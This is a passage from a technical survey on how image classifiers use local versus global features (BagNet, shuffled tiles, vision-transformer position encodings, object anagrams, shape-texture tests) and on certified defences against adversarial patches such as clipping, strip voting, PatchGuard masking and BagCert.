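Every network kept most of its accuracy when the nine large tiles of an image were shuffled, and people lost little accuracy too. The arrangement of the tiles therefore hardly mattered for networks or people, at least when the choice was among 16 broad categories.

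The drop with small tiles is harder to interpret. A 33-pixel patch barely fits into a 37-pixel tile, so shuffling would damage most of BagNet-33's patches too. The basic ResNet-50's drop to 28% is therefore compatible with both a bag of patches and a network that uses layout. Burgert and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of local shape. The newer training recipe more than doubled the 28% with the same architecture. Burgert and colleagues also note that the seams between tiles may affect the networks directly, and that some modern training distorts pictures in ways that resemble shuffling.

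VGG networks provide further evidence that seams matter. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports that most networks do well on shuffled tiles, but the VGG and Inception families do poorly. VGG-16 resembled a bag of patches in Brendel and Bethge's tests, so it should have tolerated shuffling best. The 2025 study found the task almost trivial for some architectures and very hard for others, and rejected shuffling as a way to isolate texture.

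*The Shape of Events* (2026) uses shuffled and rotated tiles to argue that a specially trained network relies on large-scale shape, and applies the same tests to VGG-16, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and RepLKNet. Without a measure of how much the seams between tiles reduce each network's accuracy, the results can't support that conclusion on their own. Doshi and colleagues use pairs of pictures built from the same tiles, which avoids comparing intact pictures with cut ones. BagNets score near chance on these pairs.

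### Transformers trained without positions

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because they already cut the picture into squares. Attention treats the resulting tokens as an unordered set, so a standard transformer gets a square's position only from a *position embedding*, a list of numbers that it adds to the token. Without these embeddings, shuffling the squares can't change the answer.

Three studies trained transformers with and without information about position:

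| Study | With positions | Without positions |
|---|---|---|
| *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) | 64.2% | 61.4% |
| *Transformer in Transformer* (2021) | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) | 82.8% | 81.2% |

The first row comes from the paper that introduced the vision transformer, and its figures are lower because the final classifier was trained on only five pictures per class. That paper calls the version without positions a "bag of patches" and describes the 2.8-point difference as large, while the 2024 paper calls its own 1.6-point difference minor.

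*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* also scrambled the pixels before cutting each picture into squares. The scrambling was the same for every picture in training and testing, so in principle the network could learn to undo it. Accuracy still fell from 82.8% to 57.6% when nearly all the pixels had moved. Losing the content of the squares lowered accuracy far more than losing their order did.

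A transformer without position information is a much more powerful bag model than BagNet. Its squares are only 16 pixels wide, but attention combines information from all of them, so the effect of a wheel can depend on whether there is also a saddle. It might even recover some of the layout, since neighbouring squares of an intact photograph match along their edges. Its 81.2% accuracy, unlike BagNet's, is therefore not a lower bound on what separate local scores can achieve. Still, a network can reach high accuracy on ImageNet without being given the squares' positions.

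### Removing positions after training

A transformer trained with position embeddings may depend on them even if one trained without them could do nearly as well. Naseer and colleagues shuffled square tiles of the images they gave to trained DeiT models and found that the models kept their accuracy better than convolutional networks did. Accuracy was relatively high when the tiles matched the model's own patches, because the content of each token then stayed intact. They concluded that position embeddings are not crucial for correct classification.

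Later measurements contradict this, at least for the finest shuffling. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, removed or shuffled the position information in trained transformers without retraining them. Giving each square another square's position embedding has the same effect as moving the squares. Some newer models use *rotary* encodings. In every layer, these rotate the lists of numbers that attention compares, by angles that depend on each square's row and column. They add nothing to the tokens. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

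| Transformer | Position information | Intact | Removed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, standard training | embedding | 81.2% | 24.9% | 28.5% |
| ViT-B, DeiT-III recipe | embedding | 84.6% | 23.5% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B, similar recipe | rotary | 84.6% | 38.8% | 34% |
| ViT-S, a smaller model | rotary | 81.3% | 24.0% | 21% |

All four networks lost more than 45 points, whereas networks trained without positions lost only 1 to 3. The four networks depend on position because they were trained with it, even though ImageNet hardly requires it. Their scores on shuffled squares are still more than 200 times chance, so they can classify many images correctly from the unordered squares alone.

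A large drop could also arise because the altered input is unlike anything in training. Mannes and colleagues checked this in the standard ViT-B by identifying 20 internal features that encode a square's row or column. When they swapped the values of these features with those from the same square of a different picture, which leaves the encoded position unchanged, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. When they swapped them between different squares of the same picture, accuracy fell by 25 points. Both swaps introduce values from another square, so the difference must come from the wrong positions. In one case, the second swap changed the answer from a coffee pot to a water jug without changing any pixels.

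How much a transformer depends on position also varies with its position encoding and the task. *LieRE* (2024) shuffled the squares of small pictures from CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.7% with one rotary encoding and from 70.0% to 10.8% with the study's own encoding, so the second network relied much more on layout even though the two had fairly similar accuracy on intact pictures. Transformers with ordinary position embeddings fell from 63.9% to 19.6% on the same pictures, but only from 40.9% to 39.5% on short video clips.

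## Deciding what the similarity says about learned solutions

BagNet reaches high accuracy on ImageNet from small patches, so the task does not require information about layout. Ordinary networks share some of BagNet's behaviour, since VGG-16 tolerates scrambled images and shows few interactions between distant regions. Brendel and Bethge infer that many networks follow a similar strategy, and that the gains over older methods came from better-tuned local features. They put this more strongly in the abstract, where they attribute most of the improvement to tuning, than in the discussion, where they write that networks resemble a bag of features "at least in part".

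### From "enough" to "used"

A network could solve ImageNet with local features, but concluding that it does requires assuming that training settles on the easiest solution. Robert Geirhos, a vision researcher who also worked in Tübingen, made this assumption explicit in an interview with The Register (2019). If detecting textures solves a dataset, he asked, "why bother checking whether the shape matches, too?" A tyre pattern that occurs only in pictures of cars may be easier to learn than the outline of a car, which is much larger and changes with the viewpoint.

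This is plausible, but training does not stop once a network has found a cue that works. As long as the network makes errors, training favours changes that reduce them, including the use of layout if that corrects even a few images. BagNet-33 makes more errors than ResNet-50, so local features may not account for all of an ordinary network's accuracy.

The transformers in the previous section are a counterexample to the assumption. Those trained with position information came to depend heavily on it, even though transformers trained without it do almost as well on ImageNet.

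The claim about older methods is easier to defend, because it doesn't require every network to work like BagNet. The best systems before deep learning had a top-5 accuracy of about 75%, and ResNet-50 has 92.9%. BagNet-33 closes 12.6 points of that 17.9-point gap, or 70%, without using layout beyond 33 pixels. Better local features could therefore explain most of the improvement. It is less certain that they do, because AlexNet and ResNet-50 also had access to layout and may have gained some of the same points from it.

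### Objections to the comparison

The network that most resembles BagNet is VGG-16, which was already an old design in 2019. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this and write that other networks share BagNet's properties to varying degrees. VGG-16's age does little to weaken the claim about older methods, because its 90.1% top-5 accuracy is already close to ResNet-50's. It matters more for claims about deep networks in general, because the resemblance weakened as networks became deeper and more accurate, and so may not extend to newer ones.

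The deeper networks also show stronger interactions between distant regions, which suggests that they do more than add up local evidence. But these interactions don't prove that the networks use layout, because a bag of features that combines its evidence non-linearly would also fail the additivity test. During peer review, Brendel and Bethge suggested non-linear combination and larger local features as two possible explanations. Either would keep the deeper networks close to bag-of-features models. Unlike BagNet, though, a network that combines evidence non-linearly could avoid classifying five loose wheels as a bicycle.

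A more general objection is that similar outputs can come from different computations. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, who introduced the error consistency statistic, point out that two systems can reach similar accuracy with very different strategies. BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 apparently did this in the closed-contour task.

As well as comparing accuracy, Brendel and Bethge changed the pictures and checked whether the networks reacted as BagNet would, which is the right kind of evidence. However, the results of each test have another possible explanation, such as shared difficulty or a texture algorithm that favours VGG networks. Together the tests make it likely that VGG-16 relies mainly on local features, but they don't settle whether the deeper networks do.

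BagNet's accuracy shows that local information is enough to do well on ImageNet. The comparisons with other trained networks give partial evidence about which of them rely on layout. Neither can show whether networks would learn to use layout if they were trained on other data or with another method.

### BagNet as a null hypothesis

Adversarial examples are pictures in which a tiny change, sometimes to a single pixel, makes a network give the wrong answer. They don't show that networks integrate information globally, because a local change can also flip the answer of a pure bag of patches. BagNet averages its patch scores, so a few patches with extreme values can outweigh hundreds of weak ones, and one pixel can affect up to 25 patches in BagNet-33. A commentary from early 2019 nevertheless cited adversarial examples as evidence of global integration. It was warning readers not to conclude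 that deep networks are nothing more than BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge do not claim.

The commentary's more useful idea was to treat BagNet as a *null hypothesis*, the simple explanation that a developer should try to rule out first. Someone building a vision system for a robot or a self-driving car would train a patch-limited model on the same task. If the full network did hardly any better than that model, it might benefit from using global information better. The commentary also suggested training the two models together, so that the full network has to extract information that BagNet cannot.

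The comparison is useful as a warning, but it can't show what a network relies on. When both networks use the newer training recipe, ResNet-50 reaches 80.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet and BagNet-33 reaches 73.0%. Some of that gap may come from ResNet-50's greater capacity, so it does not prove that ResNet-50 uses layout. Equal accuracy would not prove that ResNet-50 ignores layout either, because it could reach the same score in a different way. A clearer test needs images with the same local features but different correct labels.

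### The same tiles, two animals

Doshi and colleagues made such pictures, which they call object anagrams. Each pair uses the same 16 square tiles, arranged to form two different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant.

They produced the pairs with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the model computed two corrections, one that made the picture look more like the first animal and one that made the rearranged picture look more like the second. Their program then moved the second correction back into the original arrangement and combined it with the first. After many steps, the tiles showed the first animal in the original arrangement and the second animal when rearranged. Every prompt specified black paint on a grey background, so that fur or skin would not reveal the animal.

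There were nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. This gives 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs of different animals. The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly:

score = (number of pairs with both pictures correct) / (number of pairs).

Random guessing among nine animals would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A model whose answers didn't depend on the arrangement at all would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both pictures. It could still be right on about half of all the pictures.

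Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table shows some of them, including SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions. The last column converts the score into pairs.

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet top-1 | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Labelled pictures | 41.4% | 2.8% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | Labelled pictures | 55.1% | 1.4% | 1 |
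| BagNet-33 | Labelled pictures | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | – | 16.7% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Unlabelled pictures | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |

The supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts. The results also show that some networks can do this, which the BagNet experiments could not establish. ResNet-50 did better than the BagNets but failed on five pairs out of six, so Brendel and Bethge's account fits ResNet-50 much better than SigLIP.

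### Seams, paint and position codes

The BagNets were a control for the possibility that a model could solve the anagrams from the seams between neighbouring tiles, without using the whole animal. The tiles are 64 pixels wide and the networks' input is the central 224 by 224 pixels, so about three quarters of BagNet-33's patches cross a seam. BagNet-33 still solved only four pairs, and Doshi and colleagues conclude that features at the seams are not enough.

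This control could be stronger. The BagNets were trained on photographs, and a BagNet trained on anagrams might detect seam cues that these missed, just as BagNet detected the loose line ends in the contour task. The crop also cuts 16 pixels off the outer edges, so the two images in a pair don't show exactly the same pieces, though the BagNets' low scores suggest that this makes little difference.

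The black paint may put networks trained only on photographs at a disadvantage. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with low scores can often recognise a single anagram picture. But a model has to get both pictures right, so any difficulty with the style affects the score twice. If a model's successes on the two pictures were independent, a score of 23.6% would correspond to 49% accuracy on single pictures, and a score of 77.8% would correspond to 88%. Some of the gap between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP could therefore come from a general difference in how well they recognise painted animals.

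Three methods raised networks' preference for shape in cue-conflict pictures but hardly changed their Configural Shape Score on the anagrams. The methods were training on pictures with altered textures, training against adversarial attacks, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. Across all 86 models, preference for shape and the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. A network's preference for shape can rise because it uses texture less, without the network getting any better at recognising an arrangement.

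The position encoding mattered much more. ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% with ordinary position embeddings, 38.9% with an encoding based on relative positions and 51.4% with rotary encodings. If the training was otherwise the same, a transformer with a suitable design can learn a good deal about arrangement from labelled pictures. *When Models See Wholes*, a follow-up by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), summarises the results as a failure of supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers, which is too broad if it includes the rotary versions.

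Doshi and colleagues suspect that the training objective explains the high scores of DINOv2 and the caption-trained models. DINOv2 learns to produce similar outputs for a small crop and a larger view of the same picture, and captions usually describe the whole picture. Both objectives could train a network to relate parts to wholes. This explanation is reasonable but untested, since the models also differ in their training data.

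### Comparing the models with people

People saw each anagram picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then picked one of nine animal icons. Doshi and colleagues report that the best models approached the human score, which they call an approximate baseline and plot as a line without giving an exact number. The icons may have helped people by reminding them of each animal's shape.

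The set covers only nine kinds of animals, all drawn by one generator in one style. To check whether 72 pairs were too few, Doshi and colleagues made 1,440 more and tested all the models again. The old and new scores correlated at 0.99, so the ranking doesn't depend on the particular 72 pairs. The larger set was made the same way, so it doesn't test whether the ranking would hold for vehicles, tools or real photographs.

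Other work also suggests that some models use larger shapes. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested how models separate an object from its background. Most models used the fact that one region surrounds another, and many favoured regions that bulge outwards. Simple baselines did about as well on some test pictures, so the study could not fully rule out trivial shortcuts. Athreya (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with people on tasks such as counting series of coloured marks and recognising silhouettes. Several commercial models agreed with people much less than their benchmark accuracy would suggest.

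### Blocking attention over long distances

To find out how a high-scoring model solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. In one condition, each square could attend only to squares at most one or two steps away, counted along rows and columns. In the other, it could attend only to squares farther away than that. They restricted one layer at a time, and the token that collects information for the final answer could still attend to everything.

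Allowing only nearby squares in the middle layers sharply reduced the Configural Shape Score. Allowing only distant squares had little or no effect. Losing distant squares affected the low-scoring ViT-B/16 less. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the high score depends on interactions over more than two squares, or 28 pixels, close to the width of a BagNet-33 patch.

The two conditions differ in the number of connections they remove as well as in distance. A square in the middle of the picture has only 13 squares within two steps, including itself, and 243 beyond them, so the first condition removes about 95% of its connections and the second only 5%. A comparison with 13 randomly selected squares would help show whether the model needs distant squares in particular or just many squares. A further experiment blocked long-range attention in all layers before or after a chosen one. The effect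 was again largest in the middle layers for all four sizes of DINOv2, but this experiment didn't separate the effect of distance from that of the number of squares either.

A comparison of internal features supports the idea of a shift from parts to wholes, and it doesn't involve removing any connections. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a network's features were for three kinds of picture pairs:

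- the same tiles showing different animals
- different tiles showing different animals
- different tiles showing the same animal.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, pictures made of the same tiles were the most similar. In the last layers, pictures of the same animal were the most similar, and sharing tiles no longer made a difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same tiles were the most similar throughout, and showing the same animal raised the similarity only slightly.

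According to *When Models See Wholes*, high-scoring models keep information about each square's position intact into the deeper layers, while long-range attention adds to the information about its content. A square that shows a dark curve could then come to represent part of an ear because of the rest of the picture. BagNet has no comparable step, because it scores each patch without using anything outside it.

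### Local shape or texture?

The anagrams separate the effect of arrangement from that of local features, but they can't show which local features a network uses. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that networks mainly use texture. On cue-conflict pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 typically classifies by texture 70 to 80% of the time, while people classify by shape about 95%.

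Burgert and colleagues object that the cue-conflict test favours texture. The transferred texture includes colours and pieces of contour, and it covers the background as well as the object. When a picture of a cat is given the texture of elephant skin, any network that averages over positions therefore gets evidence from the skin almost everywhere, but from the cat's outline in only a few places. The anagram study supports the objection, because the preference for shape rose consistently across the models they tested when Doshi and colleagues removed the texture from the background of cue-conflict pictures.

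Burgert and colleagues therefore reduced one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, removed colour by turning the pictures grey, and shuffled small tiles, which they treat as a loss of local shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with smoothed surfaces and 92% without colour, but only 28% with shuffled tiles. People kept 98% with smoothed surfaces and almost all of their accuracy without colour. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

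ResNet-50 behaved differently on other kinds of pictures, relying more on colour in medical pictures and more on texture in aerial and satellite pictures, where a field or a residential area often looks like a repeating pattern. The features a network relies on evidently depend on its training data as well as its design.

The two changes were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison. By the study's own measures, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the shuffling left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

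### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described pictures from 16 categories with simple hand-designed features and measured how well the features separated the categories:

*J* = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − *J* (altered pictures) / *J* (original pictures).

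If *J* falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the pictures and weakened shape by bending them as if they were printed on rubber. Bending avoids the seams that shuffling tiles creates. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues concluded the opposite.

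The damage measure has problems too. The study used the same 800 original pictures to choose the directions that best separate the categories and to calculate the original value of *J*. Because the directions could use up to 512 dimensions, they may fit accidental details of those pictures. Any change to the pictures would then reduce *J*, even if it removed no useful information about the categories. Jiang and colleagues also note that their result depends on the chosen features, networks, pictures and types of change.

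Blurring also removes small contours, such as the edge of a beak or the strokes of a letter. At the study's standard setting, it reduced two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of their original values. Bending mostly moves and stretches larger structures. The experiment may therefore have compared fine detail with larger shapes, and a network that relied on local shape would also lose more from blurring than from bending. The two studies disagree more about what to call the networks' behavior than about the behavior itself. As the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte remarks in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, texture can be thought of as shape at a fine scale.

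Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, instead built a new test from clearer pictures of shapes and textures. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture, the test uses the rank of the correct class among all the network's guesses:

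sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct class).

A correct guess scores 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. The preference for texture is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the sensitivities to texture and shape. For an ordinary ResNet-50 it was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older cue-conflict pictures. Reporting the two sensitivities separately also shows how large they are, which the ratio hides. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second uses both far more.

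Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Versions with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. This fits the earlier point that a network can gain from extra cues even when one type of cue is enough for a good score. But their definition of shape includes small parts as well as whole outlines, so the result does not show that the more accurate networks made better use of global structure.

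"Local shape" describes BagNet's strongest patches better than "texture" does, because they showed beaks, lettering and the place where a suit meets the neck. A texture should also stay recognisable after shuffling, so the basic ResNet-50's drop to 28% is evidence against texture as its main cue, unless the seams between tiles caused most of the loss. Testing BagNet-33 on the same shuffled pictures would help measure the effect of the seams. Until someone does, "local features" is the safer term for what ordinary ImageNet networks rely on, because it covers both small shapes and textures.

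## Proving that an adversarial patch cannot change the answer

A BagNet's small receptive field lowers its accuracy but also limits the damage an attacker can do, because altering a small region of a picture changes only the scores of the image patches that overlap it. Starting in 2020, several research groups used this fact to build classifiers that, for many pictures, provably give the correct answer whatever an attacker puts in such a region.

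### What the attacker may do

An adversarial patch is the only region of an image that an attacker may alter. In the physical world, it could be a printed sticker on a stop sign. People would still recognise the sign, but a car's vision system might not. Metzen and Yatsura (2021) point out in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* that one successful pattern would work against a whole fleet of cars running the same software.

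A *threat model* states what the attacker can do. *PatchGuard* assumes a strong attacker, who can choose the pixels and location of one square patch separately for each picture and can place it anywhere, including over the object. The attacker also knows the network, its weights and the defence, and succeeds by causing any wrong answer. The defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size.

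Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to such attacks. *PatchGuard* attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a square patch covering 3% of each picture's pixels. The network misclassified 99.9% of the pictures, even though the attack tried only five random locations on each.

The first defences were heuristic. One smoothed regions of the picture that looked suspicious. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) designed attacks that took such defences into account, and the smoothing defence's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 14%. They then proposed the first defence with a proof. It computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit could take under any attack. On CIFAR-10, with patches of 5 by 5 pixels, it guaranteed a correct answer for 30.3% of the pictures. However, the classifier's accuracy on unattacked pictures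 was only 47.8%, and the method needed too much computation for ImageNet.

For a defence of this kind, *clean accuracy* is the share of unattacked pictures that the classifier gets right. *Certified accuracy* is the share of pictures that it gets right and for which a proof shows that no attack within the threat model can change the answer. It excludes pictures for which the classifier's answer is stable but wrong.

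Each proof covers one picture and doesn't involve running an attack, so a stronger attack cannot invalidate it later. If the proof fails for a picture, the picture may still be safe. The accuracy under the best possible attack therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far.

### Counting the positions within reach

Let *p* be the width of the adversarial patch, *r* the width of the receptive field and *s* the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, all in pixels. A field overlaps the adversarial patch if it starts at most *r* − 1 pixels before the patch's first pixel and no later than its last. There are *p* + *r* − 1 such starting points along each side, but the network uses only every *s*-th one. The attacker can therefore affect at most

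*w* = ⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

positions per side, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and *k* = *w*² positions in total. They form a square block in the evidence map.

A square 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide. With BagNet's spacing of 8 pixels, the formula gives these numbers:

| Model | Positions per side | Positions within reach | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 5 | 25 of 729 | 3.4% |
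| BagNet-17 | 6 | 36 of 676 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 8 | 64 of 576 | 11.1% |

In ResNet-50, whose receptive fields are wider than the picture, the same square lies within the field of most positions.

An attacker who can reach only 36 of 676 positions could still defeat a BagNet-17 that averages its evidence, because nothing limits how large the evidence at one position can be. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 in the final logits. The evidence summed over all positions then differs by 2 × 676 = 1,352, so the attacker has to shift it by about 38 at each of the 36 positions. This is realistic, since *PatchGuard* found extremely large evidence values for the wrong class in attacked pictures. A BagNet on its own therefore has no guarantee against patches, and a defence also needs a pooling rule that limits the influence of a few positions.

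### Clipping the evidence

The simplest remedy is to squeeze every value into a fixed range. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, replaced each evidence value *u* by

tanh(0.05*u* − 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1. An evidence value of 20 becomes 0 and a value of 60 becomes 0.96, while a value of 600 gains the attacker almost nothing more.

At a position within the adversarial patch's reach, the attacker can at worst push the correct class down to −1 and a rival up to 1, the ends of the range, so the position contributes at least −2 to the correct class's lead over that rival. Together, the *k* positions within reach contribute at least −2*k*. If the lead summed over the other positions is greater than 2*k*, the correct class still wins. This must hold for every rival and every location of the patch. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel square, the remaining 640 positions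 must supply a lead of more than 72, or about 0.11 per position.

This rule limits the attacker's values but leaves them in the sum, so a picture can be certified only if it has enough spare evidence to outweigh them. The rule also compresses values from unaltered parts of the picture. The capping experiments on ImageNette showed that models with small receptive fields depend on a few strong values. Clipped BagNet's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 49.5%, compared with 56.5% for an undefended BagNet-17.

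### Letting partial views vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limited each score's influence by turning it into a vote. Their program makes many partial views of a picture, each of which keeps one square block or vertical strip and replaces the rest with a special value that no real pixel has. An ordinary network classifies every view. On each view, it votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so it can vote for several classes or abstain. The class with the most votes wins.

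The method's name refers to an older technique, randomised smoothing, in which each view keeps a random set of pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from a small picture of a handwritten digit, so a program can try only a sample of them, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. This method keeps a strip of pixels instead. A picture 299 pixels wide has 299 strips of a given width, if strips that run over the right edge continue on the left, so the program can try them all and its guarantee is exact.

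Keeping the pixels together also makes a view less likely to overlap an adversarial patch. Levine and Feizi give the example of a 3 by 3 pixel patch in an 8 by 8 picture. Four randomly chosen pixels include at least one attacked pixel 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps the patch only 25% of the time.

For strips, the formula above applies in one dimension with *s* = 1. An adversarial patch of width *p* touches *k* = *p* + *r* − 1 strips of width *r*. At worst, the correct class loses *k* votes and a rival gains *k*, so the lead shrinks by at most 2*k*. A picture therefore has a certificate if

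votes for the correct class > votes for any rival + 2*k*.

(Exactly 2*k* is enough when the correct class would win a tie.) On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, with strips 25 pixels wide and squares 42 pixels wide, so the square again covers about 2% of the pixels. The square touches 66 strips, so the correct class needs a lead of more than 132 out of 299 votes. The attacker reaches 22% of the strips, compared with 5.3% of the positions in BagNet-17, but each strip shows much more of the picture than a 17-pixel image patch does.

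The option to abstain helps most when many views are empty. On handwritten digits, where a strip is often completely black, it raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, since a strip of a photograph always contains some information.

Strips have a weakness that tests with square patches don't reveal. Metzen and Yatsura found that on CIFAR-10, an adversarial patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high brings the certified accuracy of strip voting close to zero, although it has fewer pixels than a 5 by 5 square. By the formula, the patch touches 27 of the 32 strips when strips are 4 pixels wide, the best width for that data set. A certificate would then require a lead of more than 54 votes, but there are only 32. Square blocks don't have this problem, but there are many more of them to classify.

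Even strips are slow compared with a BagNet. *PatchGuard* measured 388 milliseconds per ImageNet picture for strip voting and 12 for BagNet-17.

### Masking the strongest region

Neither clipping nor voting uses the fact that all the positions within reach lie next to each other. The rule in *PatchGuard*, called *robust masking*, does. It treats each class separately:

1. Set all negative evidence to zero.
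2. Slide a window of *w* by *w* positions over the evidence map and find the location where the window contains the most evidence.
3. If that window holds more than a share *T* of the class's total evidence, mask it.
4. Add up the evidence outside the mask.

The prediction is the class with the largest sum. The default is *T* = 0, so the rule masks a window in almost every image, whether or not it has been attacked.

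To make a wrong class win, an attacker has to raise its evidence inside a window of this size. A small increase has little effect, and a large one draws the mask onto the very positions the attacker controls. The proof in *PatchGuard* makes this precise. For one wrong class, let *t* be the evidence outside the attacker's window, *e* the evidence inside it and *m* the evidence that the mask removes. The class's final score is

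*t* + *e* − *m*.

The attacker can choose *e* but not *t*. There are four cases:

- **The mask covers the attacker's window exactly.** Then *m* = *e*, and the score is *t*.
- **The mask covers a separate window.** The rule picks the window with the most evidence, so *m* is at least as large as *e*, and the score is at most *t*.
- **The mask covers part of the attacker's window.** The masked window must again contain at least as much evidence as the attacker's, so *m* ≥ *e* and the score is at most *t*.
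- **The rule masks nothing.** This happens only if *e* / (*t* + *e*) ≤ *T*, which rearranges to *e* ≤ *tT* / (1 − *T*). The score, *t* + *e*, is then at most *t* / (1 − *T*).

The upper limit in all four cases is *t* / (1 − *T*), however large the attacker makes the evidence. When *T* = 0, the limit is *t*, so a wrong class cannot score more than its evidence from the untouched part of the picture.

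The attacker can also weaken the correct class. Negative evidence counts as zero, so the attacker does the most damage by erasing all of the correct class's evidence inside the window. The mask then removes the strongest remaining window. Leaving some evidence in place would not hurt the correct class more, because it would raise the class's total by that amount and the strongest window by at most that amount. The correct class therefore keeps at least the evidence outside both windows.

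To certify a picture, the program compares each wrong class's upper limit with the correct class's lower limit for every location of the attacker's window. If the upper limit never exceeds the lower limit, no adversarial patch of the assumed size can change the answer. For BagNet-17 on ImageNet, the comparison covers 21 × 21 = 441 locations and 999 wrong classes.

*PatchGuard* illustrates the difference from voting with a row of 11 votes, where C is correct and W is wrong:

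C C W C C W C C W C C

Suppose the attacker controls any three neighbouring votes, and the correct class leads 8 to 3. Voting does not certify this row, because it requires a lead of more than 2 × 3 = 6 and the lead is only 5. But one of any three neighbouring votes is already W, so the attacker can change only two votes, and the correct class still wins 6 to 5. Robust masking does certify the row, because the wrong class keeps at most the two votes outside the attacker's window, while the correct class has six there and loses at most two of them to the mask.

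Masking part of every picture hardly affects clean accuracy, because local evidence is so redundant. On ImageNette, removing a window of 6 by 6 positions lowered BagNet-17's accuracy from 95.9% to 95.8%, averaged over all locations of the window. For 92.7% of the pictures, the answer was correct wherever the window was placed. Raising the threshold *T* is a poor way to protect clean accuracy. With *T* = 1, which turns masking off, clean accuracy on ImageNette was only half a percentage point higher than with *T* = 0, and certified accuracy fell from 86.7% to zero.

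Training can make the evidence even more redundant. After ordinary training, *PatchGuard* trained BagNet-17 for another 20 epochs while masking the window with the most evidence for the correct class, so that the network had to use evidence from the rest of the image. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 13.3% to 26.0%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

### Training for the certificate

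Metzen and Yatsura trained their defence, BagCert, for certification from the start. It uses a network like BagNet that ends with a step function, which turns each score into 1 if it is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Each image patch can thus support several classes or none, and the network predicts the class with the most support. This resembles Levine and Feizi's voting, except that a single pass through the network produces all the votes.

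BagCert also has a tighter condition for a certificate. For each location of the adversarial patch, it considers only the positions out of reach and requires

lead over each rival at those positions > *k*.

At each position the patch can affect, the worst outcome is a score of 0 for the correct class and 1 for a rival, which contributes −1 to the correct class's lead. All *k* such positions together contribute at least −*k*, so the patch cannot change the answer if the correct class leads every rival by more than *k* in total over the other positions.

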